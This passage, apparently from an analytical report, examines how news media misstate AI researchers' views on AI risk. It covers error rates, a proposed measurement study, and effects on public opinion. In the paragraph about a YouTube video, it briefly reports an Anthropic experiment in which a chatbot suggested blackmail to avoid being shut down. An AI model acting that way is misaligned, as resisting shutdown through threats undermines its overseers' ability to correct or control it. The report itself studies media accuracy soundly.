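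Fast Company Middle East's *POV* blamed the episode on tired journalists under pressure to publish quickly, and called the original account a "shady blog post". Calling it shady is unfair to the reporters, because the post came from the conference's host and quoted a senior officer about his own field. Haste is a better explanation. Vice had asked two Air Force units for comment but published without an answer, and the denial arrived within hours. The BBC also found defence and AI experts who were "very sceptical" of the story, so a call to an independent specialist might have stopped it.

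### Why complaints cannot give an error rate

Complaints identify some of the inaccurate stories but don't show how many stories there were in total. Six inaccurate stories would be alarming out of twenty but trivial out of twenty thousand. People don't complain about being quoted correctly, so there is no comparable record of the accurate stories.

Complaints also reveal only some of the faulty stories. In Maier's follow-up study, only 11% of the sources who found factual errors told the newspaper. Probably even fewer complain in public. Even the AI Futures Project's detailed reply did not mention eWeek's subheading or TechCentral.ie's wrong date, and Barez does not appear to have objected publicly to the headline about him.

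Conn wrote that scientists rarely get a chance to defend themselves, but the people in these cases are exceptions. Hinton is famous, Bender has a newsletter, Kokotajlo's group has a blog, and an institute with its own website defended Russell. A doctoral student whose only interview was misreported would be much harder to find.

Researchers also choose which errors to complain about. Bender objected when an article made her sound more impressed by AI, and Kokotajlo's group objected to stories that made it look overconfident. A researcher who wants the public to worry about AI has less reason to complain if a reporter drops a "might" and makes the warning stronger. Counting complaints therefore can't show whether the news exaggerates AI risk more often than it plays it down.

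Some complaints, such as Hinton's first tweet and part of Conn's rebuttal, are mistaken or too strong. A list of complaints could therefore include accurate stories and miss many inaccurate ones. To estimate how often the news misstates researchers, someone would have to take a random sample of AI stories and ask all the researchers in them, including those who never complained.

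## What error rate should we expect in coverage of AI risk?

No survey appears to have asked the sources quoted in AI news whether the stories were accurate. Researchers have coded the text of AI stories and asked AI experts about the public debate in general, but neither approach shows whether a reporter presented a particular expert's views correctly.

The closest survey evidence comes from *AI Perception vs. Reality*, a 2025 report chapter by a panel under the roboticist Rodney Brooks. Among the AI researchers who answered, 79% disagreed that the current perception of AI's capabilities matches reality, and 78% wanted the field to organise fact-checks of claims about AI. But only 36% of the people who took the survey chose to answer this part, and they were probably the ones most annoyed by hype. The question also didn't mention the news, so a researcher thinking of company advertisements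 would have given the same answer.

Other evidence of discontent is just as indirect and gives no error rate. When O'Donovan and colleagues asked AI researchers for their main worry, 5.4% named public misunderstanding of AI and 5.1% named hype. Silicon Republic's *Should we believe the hype?* quotes someone who had talked to AI researchers and found some "very concerned" that reporters had misquoted them.

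### What the content studies count

Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024) collected 5,846 articles for *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*. The articles were published on 18 popular news websites in the six months before and after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Software labelled the situations that each sentence about AI described, such as a warning or a risk. The number of articles rose from 132 a month to 842, a little over sixfold, though the abstract gives the increase as tenfold. The share of articles with at least one danger label rose from 37.7% to 44.8%, and warnings became up to three times as common.

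Two people then read 400 of the sentences with danger labels. One judged that AI was the source of the danger in 35% of the earlier sentences and 64% of the later ones, while the other put the figures at 31% and 67.5%. Much of the increase came from specific abuses such as fraud, but vague threats also roughly doubled, to about 30% of the sentences. A reporter who writes only of "AI risks" leaves out most of what an expert like Tegmark argues.

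More warnings in the news do not mean more errors. The study period ended on 31 May 2023, so it included the pause letter, Hinton's resignation and the extinction statement. Experts were warning more, and reporters would have misled readers by ignoring this. The share of labels that marked speakers making statements also rose, from 2.5% to 3.5%. Some of these speakers were chatbots, but reporters were probably also quoting experts more, which gave them more chances to misquote.

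Extinction makes up a small part of AI news. For *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos collected 42,853 English-language articles that outlets in 27 countries published between January 2022 and October 2024. GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, found negative effects of AI in 16,312 of them and sorted the effects into categories. Societal risks, such as lost jobs and election manipulation, appeared in 50.6% of those articles. Existential risks appeared in 7.2% of them, or 2.8% of all the articles collected. Right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risks somewhat more often than left-leaning ones (9.1% against 6.8%).

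O'Donovan and colleagues contrast the 3% of researchers who worry most about existential risk with the subject's prominence in the media. The article counts don't support that contrast very well. Allaham and colleagues' category includes misaligned AI and loss of control, so the fairer comparison is with the roughly 10% of researchers who named any of those worries. Even that comparison is loose, because an article can mention several risks, and a magazine cover counts the same as a paragraph near the end of a business story.

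The same team looked more closely at six countries in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), using much of the same material. About a fifth of the American articles on negative effects covered failures and limits of AI systems. Under this heading, left-leaning American outlets tended to describe weak guardrails, while right-leaning ones described extinction or loss of control. Right-leaning outlets also wrote most about misuse (43.1% of their articles), including complaints that people would make AI "woke". A survey that covers experts in only one part of the press could therefore miss much of the coverage of AI risk.

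In *A checklist of eighteen pitfalls in AI journalism*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2022) looked for faults in more than 50 stories from the *New York Times*, CNN, the *Financial Times*, TechCrunch and VentureBeat. The pitfalls include pictures of robots in stories about software, company publicity repeated as fact, accuracy figures without caveats, and limitations left to the last few paragraphs. On their blog, AI Snake Oil, they report 19 problems in one *Times* article about an educational product.

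Their ninth pitfall, wrong claims about what a study found, is the closest to misstating an expert. It can happen without a misquotation, as in a CNN story headlined "AI may be as effective as medical specialists at diagnosing disease." The study it covered had found that fewer than 1% of papers on such tools followed robust reporting practices. An expert quoted at the end of the story called this the real message, and could have approved every quoted word but still objected to the story.

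The list was meant to help readers and reporters, and it can't supply an error rate. Using it to count errors would also mark some accurate reporting as faulty. The first pitfall is describing AI systems as acting without human supervision, or implying that they may soon be able to. A reporter who explained Hinton's fears correctly would fall into it, even though the objection would be to Hinton's opinion and not to the reporting.

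### Which experts reporters choose

A story can quote everyone correctly and still mislead through its choice of experts. Most criticism of AI news is about this choice, and the critics disagree about which side it favors.

The researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt thinks reporters amplify alarm because frightening stories attract readers. In Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, she mentions a *Guardian* writer who said a piece on worst-case scenarios for AI had five times as many readers as one on best-case scenarios. Her main complaint is that reporters quote warnings without explaining who is behind them. She names two overlapping movements, rationality and effective altruism, and three wealthy donors who she says made possible hundreds of organisations devoted to existential risk.

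Readers would benefit from knowing who funds a warning, and reporters could easily add a clause saying so. They should then do the same for people who play down the danger, many of whom work for companies that sell AI. Weiss-Blatt is less convincing when she writes that "the validity of the claims hardly matters" by now. A reader who wants to know whether AI might kill people cares more about whether the argument is right than about who funded it.

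In *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, Nielsen, then director of the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism, concludes that news coverage is mostly too positive about AI. Nielsen cites a 2018 British study in which nearly 60% of articles were tied to industry products or announcements. Industry supplied 33% of the sources, almost twice as many as universities. A review of 30 studies also found largely positive coverage. But most of this research predates ChatGPT, so it doesn't contradict the later rise in warnings.

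Studies of leading newspapers have found more caution than hype. In *Disappointment or hype?*, Vicsek et al. (2026) coded 208 articles from three American dailies in the year before the generative AI boom. The tone was generally cautious, but more positive when only developers or vendors discussed their own tools. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes similarly critical coverage in leading American, Dutch and Brazilian newspapers up to September 2023. *The Many Morals of AI* (2026) found that North American coverage stresses caution more than coverage elsewhere, but much of the difference disappears after adjusting for the generally more negative tone of North American news.

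Other people think the news understates the danger. Tegmark's comparison of AI with an approaching asteroid implies this, and SAN's *AI is evolving faster than the news can tell you what’s happening* makes the related point that AI changes faster than reporters can cover it. Counting stories can't show whether they're right, because the right amount of coverage depends on the size of the danger. Mentioning extinction in 2.8% of AI stories seems low if its chance is 5%, the median in AI Impacts' surveys, but is plenty if the chance is effectively zero, as LeCun believes.

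A small group of experts gets most of the attention. According to Ryazanov and colleagues, the Reuters Institute's 2019 study *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?* found that the ten most cited AI scholars took up 70% of the media space in both Britain and the United States, and that women made up only 6% of the experts. In Sweden, *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024) looked at who wrote 74 articles about AI. Academics wrote 31 of them, but only a few of these academics drew attention to existential risk, and one mathematician wrote four articles.

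None of these findings shows that reporters misstate the people they choose to quote. A newspaper could quote the same ten scholars every week without error, or quote a wide range of researchers and misstate them all.

### An estimate

Without a direct survey, the best available estimate starts from surveys of other news. If the main expert in each AI risk story checked it against a list of about 14 faults, as in the general surveys, a reasonable starting point is that 60% of stories would have at least one error. Maier found 61% for American newspapers, and the much higher rates for science news came partly from longer checklists.

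Technical content should raise the error rate. When OpenAI showed a robot solving a cube puzzle, the *Washington Post* wrote that the researchers said they "didn't 'explicitly program'" it to solve the puzzle. JPT, a magazine for petroleum engineers, explains that a conventional algorithm from 1992 worked out which faces to turn, and that the robot had learned only to handle the cube. The *Post* later issued a correction.

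The error rate should rise further because arguments about AI risk contain probabilities and conditions, and missing qualifiers were the most common fault in Singer's study of news about hazards. Experts on AI risk also disagree sharply, so a phrase that seems neutral to a reporter may sound like the other side's view to the person quoted.

Text written by AI probably matters less so far. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) checked 100 articles that a detector had labelled as AI-generated and 100 labelled as human-written. It found invented claims, sometimes including fabricated quotations, in 41% of the first group and 5% of the second. But at three reputable newspapers, the detector flagged AI use in only 0.71% of news articles, so the 36-point gap adds about a quarter of a percentage point to the overall share of articles with invented claims.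 If a newspaper generated a tenth of its articles with AI, the increase would be 3.6 points.

Specialist reporters may lower the error rate. A few journalists write a large share of AI news. Ryazanov and colleagues cite a sample of 3,098 articles from four outlets, of which Cade Metz alone wrote more than 200. Someone who has covered AI for years is less likely to confuse a language model with a robot, or a median with a mode. However, general reporters also cover extinction stories, and they may write one a year.

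Many of the experts also have a public platform, which gives reporters a reason to be careful. Their arguments are often available in essays, papers and podcasts, so a reporter can check a paraphrase without calling anyone. But this only helps if reporters check, and they still confused the dates in the AI Futures Project's forecasts even though the project had published all of them.

It seems reasonable to add between 5 and 15 points for the harder material and to subtract up to 15 for specialists and public records. That gives a low estimate of 60 + 5 − 15 = 50% and a high one of 60 + 15 = 75%. These adjustments are guesses. If specialists write most AI risk stories, the rate is probably near the bottom of the range.

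Most of those errors would be minor, so it helps to estimate the more serious ones separately:

| What counts as an error | Basis | Expected share of stories |
|---|---|---|
| Anything the main expert marks | General and science surveys, adjusted as above | 50–75% |
| A misquotation or distorted quotation, according to the expert | About 30% of American stories, and up to half as many again for scientists | 30–45% |
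| A misstatement of the expert's position that a neutral judge would confirm | Between a third and just over half of the complaints in the row above | 10–25% |

The last row depends most on judgement. San Jose reporters accepted 22% of the complaints against them, but they were judging their own work, so a neutral judge would probably accept more. Caulfield's coders found problems in 11% of genetics articles, which is near the bottom of the range, while Singer found substantial differences from the research paper in two-fifths of stories, which is well above the range. The true figure could easily be half or twice the middle of this range.

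These figures are for one expert per story. If a reporter has a 17% chance of misstating each expert and quotes three, the chance of misstating at least one is 1 − 0.83³, or about 43%, assuming the errors are independent. An AI researcher deciding whether to give an interview should use the 17% figure, while an editor should use the 43% because they are responsible for the whole story.

We can't tell from the estimates whether the errors exaggerate the danger or play it down. Sources in general news stories complained more often about sensationalism than understatement, but AI stories include experts on both sides, so a story could exaggerate both Hinton's certainty of disaster and LeCun's certainty of safety.

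### How to measure it

A direct study would mostly combine methods that researchers have already used:

1. Collect AI risk stories from national newspapers, broadcasters, news agencies and specialist websites for a year, saving each story as first published.
2. Draw a random sample and list every expert whom each story quotes or whose views it describes.
3. Send the experts their stories within a week and ask about errors.
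4. Send each complaint to the reporter.
5. Compare disputed passages with recordings, transcripts or published papers.
6. Have coders judge those passages without knowing who complained.

Collecting the sample requires subscriptions to paywalled sites. Allaham and colleagues could retrieve only about a quarter of the articles they had selected for the 27-country study, mostly because of paywalls and missing pages. A study of free websites alone would leave out the *New York Times*.

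The study should also cover experts who warn about extinction, experts who reject the warnings and experts who are unsure. The researchers should classify them from their earlier writings before sending any questionnaires. Otherwise the study could measure one camp's annoyance with the news instead of the error rate. The sample should include people whom a reporter cited without an interview, since the reporter gave them no chance to explain their view.

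Experts should mark errors only in what the story says about them, because San Jose sources also marked errors in other people's statements. Each expert should answer separately whether they said the words attributed to them, whether the story gives their view correctly, and whether it makes them sound more or less worried than they are. A few questions about AI risk would be useful, such as whether the story kept the timeframe of an estimate. The rest of the checklist should match Maier's so the results are comparable.

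Asking reporters to reply would show how many errors both sides accept, as in San Jose. Recordings would help check the other complaints, though some reporters will refuse to share them. The researchers could ask experts to record their own interviews, with the reporter's consent, and could use public recordings when a quotation comes from a podcast or hearing. They should report complaints that nobody can check as a separate group instead of counting them for either side.

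For the blind coding, the researchers should mix the disputed passages with undisputed ones and remove the names of the expert and the outlet. Coders would then decide whether each passage claims more than the transcript, less, or the same. Coding the undisputed passages would also reveal mistakes that experts missed or didn't mind. Coders might still recognise a famous argument, so each pair of coders should include one person who takes AI risk seriously and one who doubts it.

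Two coders from different fields may disagree a lot. Ryazanov and colleagues had two people, one with a background in computer science and the other in social science, judge whether sentences described AI in human terms. They agreed on only about 60% to 65% of the sentences, and the team attributed the disagreement mainly to their different backgrounds. A study of misstatement should report how often coders disagree as well as the verdict they settle on after discussion.

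### How many stories

For a margin of error of five percentage points with 95% confidence, the required number of replies is

n = 1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 0.05² ≈ 385.

The two values of 0.5 come from assuming an error rate of 50%, which requires the largest sample. If half the experts reply, the researchers have to send out about 770 stories, each to one expert. They would need 567 at Maier's response rate of 68% and 2,567 at the 15% that AI Impacts got in 2023, though experts are probably more willing to comment on a story about themselves than to fill in a general survey.

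At the rate in the 27-country study, finding 770 stories would mean searching about 28,000 AI articles. That study found roughly 35 articles a month that mentioned existential risk, so 770 would take 22 months, and some of those articles quoted no expert. Access to paywalled sites should shorten that time considerably.

Porlezza and colleagues contacted each source only once, but because there are few prominent AI experts, a study of AI news that followed this rule would lose many stories about people like Hinton. If each expert instead judged three stories on average, the replies would no longer be independent, because a strict person is likely to be strict about all three. With a correlation of 0.2 between one person's answers, the sample would have to be 1 + (3 − 1) × 0.2 = 1.4 times as large, or about 540 replies and 1,080 stories.

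Comparing two camps would take even more replies. With about 190 replies from people who warn about extinction and 190 from their critics, the margin for the difference between their error rates would be ten points. Cutting it to five would require about 770 replies from each group. The margin for a single error rate would be smaller if errors were rare. For example, if coders confirmed a misstatement in 15% of 385 stories, it would be about 3.6 points.

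All these margins of error allow only for chance. The experts who don't reply could shift the result by far more, as in the earlier surveys, so money would be better spent on sending a second reminder or telephoning them than on adding another few hundred stories.

### Could a language model do the coding?

Language models can already sort large numbers of news articles fairly well. For the six-country study, Allaham and colleagues compared GPT-4o's answers with human coding. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of true cases a model finds with the share of its findings that are right, and has a maximum of 1. GPT-4o scored 0.82 at deciding whether an article described an effect of AI and 0.90 at sorting negative effects into seven categories. It also summarised the negative effects properly in 48 of 50 articles.

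Its average score fell to 0.60 on a finer list of categories in the 27-country study. The researchers read its mistakes and found that many were plausible alternatives, but it had put 14.6% of all the summaries in a plainly wrong category. Newer models would probably do better, but sorting a story by subject is much easier than noticing that a reporter has changed "might" to "will".

*Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, a study in *Royal Society Open Science*, found that models failed to summarise research accurately, according to Digital Content Next. A model that drops qualifiers from its own summaries may also overlook a dropped qualifier in the news. The coding should therefore compare the full passage with the full transcript, without summarising either first.

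Even a good model would raise many false alarms. Suppose 15% of passages misstate the expert, and the model detects 90% of these but also flags 10% of the accurate ones. In 1,000 passages it would flag 135 real misstatements and 85 accurate passages, so 39% of its accusations would be wrong. The researchers could still recover the true rate if they knew how often the model errs:

true rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-alarm rate) = (22% − 10%) ÷ (90% − 10%) = 15%.

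To learn those two rates, the researchers would need people to code a random sample of both flagged and unflagged passages. It would be sensible to have a model search the 28,000 articles and match quotations to transcripts, and have people judge whether the articles misstate the experts. If nobody recorded an interview, the model would have nothing to compare the story with, so the researchers would still have to ask the expert.

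## What does misreporting do to public understanding of AI risk?

Misstating an expert's views affects public understanding only if people see the story, take in the distorted part, remember it and change their beliefs. Psychologists have shown that people take in misleading headlines and often keep relying on false information after a correction. There is much less evidence on how many people see distorted stories about AI risk, or whether those stories change anyone's mind.

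### Who sees the stories

The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,320 US adults in June and July and found that 76% had heard, read or seen at least a moderate amount about AI, while only 5% had come across nothing at all. Little of this was probably about extinction, since Allaham and colleagues found existential risks in just 2.8% of AI articles up to October 2024. If 17% of those articles misstated their main expert, a rate near the middle of the range estimated earlier, then about one in 210 AI articles would cover existential risks and misstate their main expert. If each article quoted three experts and misstated each at the same rate, about one in 83 would cover existential risks and misstate at least one expert. These figures leave out people who see only the headline, and coverage of extinction may have grown since 2024.

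Overall views of AI also seem fairly stable. In the Annenberg survey of February and March, 42% expected AI to affect the country negatively, and four months later 39% did, a change within the margin of error. But opinion about AI can move quickly, at least when it concerns local construction. Opposition to new data centers in people's own area rose from 49% to 61% over the same four months.

### Misleading headlines

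A headline can mislead without being false. In *The Effects of Subtle Misinformation in News Headlines* (2014), Ecker, Lewandowsky and colleagues gave people articles with headlines that stressed a secondary point instead of the main one. According to an account quoted in StatsChat's *How headlines sometimes matter* (2014), people who read factual articles remembered the trend in the headline, such as a falling burglary rate, better than the opposite trend in the text. They still drew sound conclusions, apparently because they noticed the mismatch and allowed for it.

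With opinion articles, however, a headline suggesting that genetically modified food was dangerous led people to predict higher health costs than the article justified. Stories about AI risk are probably closer to opinion articles, since they consist largely of experts' opinions about the future and readers have few facts to check the headline against. But nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with AI stories.

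Some coverage of this research had the same fault. Smithsonian Magazine's headline, *This Headline Is Trying to Manipulate You, And It's Working*, makes a claim about motive that the experiments didn't test. It also omits the finding that readers of the factual articles corrected for their headlines. Pacific Standard's title, *Poorly Chosen Headlines Can Hurt Your Memory*, is fair.

Even after a correction, people still use false information to explain an event, which psychologists call the *continued influence effect*. Rich and Zaragoza, in *The continued influence of implied and explicitly stated misinformation in news reports* (2016), found that corrections worked less well when a report had implied a false cause than when it had stated one. Corrections may therefore do less for misstated experts, because many of their complaints concern an implication. Hinton, for example, objected in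 2023 to a motive that readers would infer.

The best-known real case is a vaccine scare. *Misinformation and Its Correction* (Lewandowsky, Ecker and colleagues, 2012) describes how a 1998 study suggesting a link between a vaccine and autism caused considerable fear in Britain, although health organizations immediately pointed to the lack of evidence. But parents had a strong reason to remember the claim because they had to decide whether to vaccinate their own children, whereas few readers have to decide anything after a story about superintelligence.

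### Experiments on AI risk messages

Emily Bender and other critics argue that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI does now. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested this claim with 10,800 people, most of them American and the rest British. Participants saw five headlines with opening lines about extinction, present harms or benefits, and a control group saw none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they differed only in content.

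The table shows the effect of the extinction headlines. The last column is the probability of getting a result at least this large by chance, adjusted for the number of tests.

| What people rated | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
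| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Impact of immediate harm, if it occurs | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

Only the drop of 0.42 supports the critics. It came from Study 2, in which each person rated one statement of each kind, and it disappeared in Study 3, which was larger and had everyone rate all the statements. Participants in every group also thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones. The experiments are therefore fairly good evidence against the idea that reading about extinction makes individuals care less about bias or lost jobs. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that they can't show whether talk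 of extinction diverts research money or regulators' attention.

The effect on answers about existential risk was small too. Even five headlines in a row shifted them by only a quarter of a point, about 6% of the range of a five-point scale. Participants read the headlines and answered in the same survey, so the effect may have faded by the next day.

Hoes and Gilardi compared extinction headlines with no headlines. To learn what misreporting does, someone would have to compare an accurate headline with a distorted one, for example Hubinger's estimate with and without "within the next decade". The difference would presumably be smaller. Suppose it were 0.05 points, a fifth of the effect of the five headlines, and that individual answers had a standard deviation of 1 point. For an 80% chance of detecting it, each group would need

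n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 1² ÷ 0.05² ≈ 6,270 people,

or about 12,500 in all, more than took part in all three experiments. Nobody appears to have done this, which makes the step from a distorted story to a changed belief about AI the least certain of all.

Full arguments don't seem to change people's minds much either. For AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, Americans estimated, before and after reading one argument, the chance that very advanced AI would cause extinction or severe loss of human power. Their estimates rose by an average of 1.3 percentage points. About 20% of people raised their estimates, 15% lowered them and the rest didn't change them. In an early round that also listed counterarguments, 21 people lowered their estimates and seven raised them.

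The poll was casual, as its organizers say, and one result suggests that many of the changes were noise. One of the eleven arguments was a dummy that said only that AI might contribute a lot to music production. It raised estimates more than two of the real arguments did, and people rated it the third most compelling.

The argument that experts put a substantial probability on extinction, such as 5%, did worst. A commenter on the post suggested that people had started with higher estimates and moved towards 5%, which is plausible because the median starting estimate was 11%. If the commenter is right, a newspaper that correctly reports the researchers' median could make its readers less worried.

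An hour with a committed advocate had a larger effect. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed people before and after a Harvard talk by Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, a physicist, put counterarguments to him. Among the 89 people who completed both surveys, the average risk estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. It rose 12 points among the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered theirs.

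These people had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, about half of the audience is missing from the results, and the speaker helped write the paper. The figures would also be easy to misreport as a dramatic shift. People chose from ranges, so the median rose from 50% to 70% when the middle person's answer moved to the next range, and most people (61%) didn't change their answer.

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) showed 1,063 Americans 18 messages about AI, four at a time, and asked them to pick the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk did worst. The Seismic Foundation, which led the work, wants to mobilize the public on AI, so it was interested in what would make people sign a petition. Someone can believe a warning about extinction and still find a message about their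 children more compelling.

### Polls of the public and of experts

The American public is much gloomier about AI than the people who work on it. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports how 5,410 adults and 1,013 AI experts answered the same Pew Research Center questions in 2024.

| View | Public | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the US over 20 years | 17% | 56% |
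| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 51% | 15% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs over 20 years | 64% | 39% |
| Highly concerned about AI giving people inaccurate information | 66% | 70% |
| Highly concerned about biased decisions by AI | 55% | 55% |

The gap between the experts and the public doesn't prove that the news has misled anyone. 76% of the experts expected AI to benefit them personally, against 24% of the public, and someone who fears for their job may understand AI well. The experts were more pessimistic than the public about truck drivers, with 62% expecting fewer such jobs, compared with 33% of the public.

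Americans' answers about extinction from AI depend heavily on whether they are asked about concern or likelihood. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Only 27% of the 3,008 registered voters in a poll by The Argument, a magazine, thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct. A person who puts the chance at 5%, like the median AI researcher, could reasonably be concerned, so the 73% does not show that the public disagrees with the experts. The 27% is better evidence of a gap, since few people would call a 5% chance "likely".

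News outlets exaggerated some of these polls. In September 2026, three of them covered what seems to have been the same Politico poll. The Express Tribune's headline was *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), Common Dreams' was *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026), and Landymore's (2026) was *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*. People can judge that a risk exists without being terrified of it, so the last headline makes quite a different claim from the first.

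The Argument's own headline for Jain (2026), *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, understates one finding and overstates another. It weakens "likely" to "could", and it treats leaving AI out of one's top two issues as not caring. A voter may care a great deal about AI and still put the cost of living and health care first.

The most direct way to look for damage from misreporting would be to poll people on what they think AI experts believe, but such polls are hard to find. A pollster could ask how many AI researchers out of 100 put the chance of extinction or a similar disaster at 10% or more. But based on AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the correct answer could be anywhere from 38 to 51, depending on which of the survey's questions the pollster used.

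### The climate parallel

Climate change is the best-studied case of news that misstates what experts believe as a group. *Balance as Bias* (Boykoff and Boykoff, 2004) sampled 636 articles that four leading American newspapers published between 1988 and 2002. In 53% of them, reporters gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans were contributing to global warming and the view that natural changes explained it. Scientific assessments increasingly attributed the warming to humans, so this even-handed reporting, which researchers call *false balance*, made the field look more divided than it was.

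Newspapers have largely stopped misrepresenting the human role in climate change. *Balance as bias, resolute on the retreat?* (McAllister et al., 2021) examined 4,856 articles published between 2005 and 2019 in 17 newspapers from five countries, and found that about 90% represented that role accurately.

False balance can mislead even people who have the right figures. *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?* (Koehler, 2016) describes a study in which participants were told how many experts took each side of various issues. Participants who also read a comment from one expert on each side were worse at distinguishing issues on which experts agreed from those on which they were split.

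Telling people about expert agreement mostly changes what they think experts believe. In *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*, Večkalov, Geiger and colleagues (2024) told some of their 10,527 participants about that consensus. This raised participants' estimates of scientific agreement by 0.47 standard deviations, which would put the average person who was told above about 68% of those who weren't. Their own beliefs about climate change moved by only 0.06 to 0.10 standard deviations (above 52% to 54% of those who weren't told), and their support for public action did not directly change. If AI works the same way, a story that misstates expert opinion will mislead readers about what experts believe without much changing how worried they are themselves.

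The parallel with climate science fails on the main point, because AI experts agree far less than climate scientists do. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* compares skepticism about AI safety with the skepticism about climate science that delayed policy, but the comparison assumes that the AI skeptics are wrong. A commenter in the online discussion *Is there an equally high level of expert consensus* says that AI risk isn't a field of study in the way climate science is, so it is unclear who the experts are.

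A balanced story about AI can also mislead. If a reporter quotes Yampolskiy putting the risk at 99% and LeCun putting it at effectively zero, readers may conclude that the typical expert puts it near 50%, ten times the median in AI Impacts' surveys. Quoting someone near the median would fix this, but an answer like "probably not, though I wouldn't rule it out" is dull to quote.

### Films, videos and company warnings

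Many people get their ideas about AI risk from somewhere other than the news. Trippenbach and colleagues think films such as *The Matrix* and *Terminator* help audiences imagine losing control of AI, but leave them thinking that such a loss of control belongs with superhero villains. That could explain why readers expect a hateful machine even when a reporter describes Tegmark's argument correctly.

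Campaigners now pay for online videos. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, the British group ControlAI reports just over 8,000 views for all the videos on its own channel in 2025 and 2026, and 1.6 million for one paid YouTube collaboration. The trailer for the documentary *The AI Doc* has had 5.8 million views. A newspaper article that misquotes a researcher may well have a smaller audience than that collaboration or the trailer.

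Video makers have the same incentives as headline writers. Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel about AI safety, made a video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested it could use blackmail to avoid a shutdown. The video flopped. Spartz then changed "blackmail" in the title to "murder", and the video reached 10 million views. The new title had some basis in a detail deep in Anthropic's paper, but it moved the emphasis to the most frightening part, a change scientists often complain about in news stories.

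The leaders of AI companies also speak to the public directly. Landymore presents the Politico poll as a sign that Americans accept these leaders' warnings. Yet 74% of respondents to the Quinnipiac University Poll had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. People may believe a warning from someone they distrust if it seems to go against the speaker's interests, or they may distrust the companies because they already think AI is dangerous.

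### AI assistants

AI assistants can add errors when they summarize the news. In a test the BBC published in February 2025, its journalists found significant problems in 51% of the answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to 100 questions about the news. Of the quotations the assistants attributed to BBC articles, 13% were altered or did not appear in the article. The European Broadcasting Union and the BBC repeated the test that October with 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries, which judged about 3,000 answers. They found a significant problem in 45%, poor sourcing in 31% and major inaccuracies in 20%.

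Adrienne Lehrer found that writers changed the wording of 40% to 90% of their quotations, compared with the assistants' 13%. But those writers worked from speech, often from memory, while the assistants only had to copy a printed sentence. Companies have since replaced the AI models in both tests, so current error rates could be quite different.

An assistant can also repeat a newspaper's mistake and add its own. If 17% of AI risk stories misstate their main expert, and an assistant independently makes a major error in 20% of its answers about those stories, then about 34% of the answers would contain at least one of these errors (1 − 0.83 × 0.80). This is a rough upper estimate of how many answers misstate the expert, because many of the assistant's errors would concern something else. Neither percentage comes from a test specific to AI risk.

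Readers may not check what they read. In a YouGov (2026) survey of 1,099 American adults, 47% trusted AI at least a fair amount to provide accurate information, and 45% trusted it not much or not at all.

### Whether the news makes people too worried

The public seems more worried about extinction than AI researchers are, which is what we would expect if the news exaggerated the danger. The median estimate in the AI Impacts poll of the public was 11%, about twice the researchers' median. But the two groups answered different questions, and people gave noticeably lower numbers when they chose from ranges instead of using a text box or slider. Films or a general distrust of technology companies could also explain the difference.

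In Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026), the share of adults more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023 and has stayed between 50% and 52% since. Warnings in the news became much more common in 2023, but many people also first used a chatbot that year, so the timing doesn't show whether the warnings caused the rise.

Concern about AI ending the human race has risen among liberals but not conservatives. In 2023, 46% of Americans told YouGov they were concerned about this. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern has since gone from 42% to 61% among liberals and from 45% to 44% among conservatives. If exaggerated stories were the main cause, we might expect concern to have risen more among conservatives, since Allaham and colleagues found slightly more mentions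 of existential risk in right-leaning outlets. But their data end in 2024, and party politics may matter more than news coverage.

Some errors, such as the headline that left out Hubinger's ten-year timeframe, make the danger sound smaller. The Philadelphia Inquirer states that most AI experts see no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to humanity. That may be true of *imminent* danger, but a hurried reader could easily conclude that most experts dismiss the risk altogether, which the surveys contradict.

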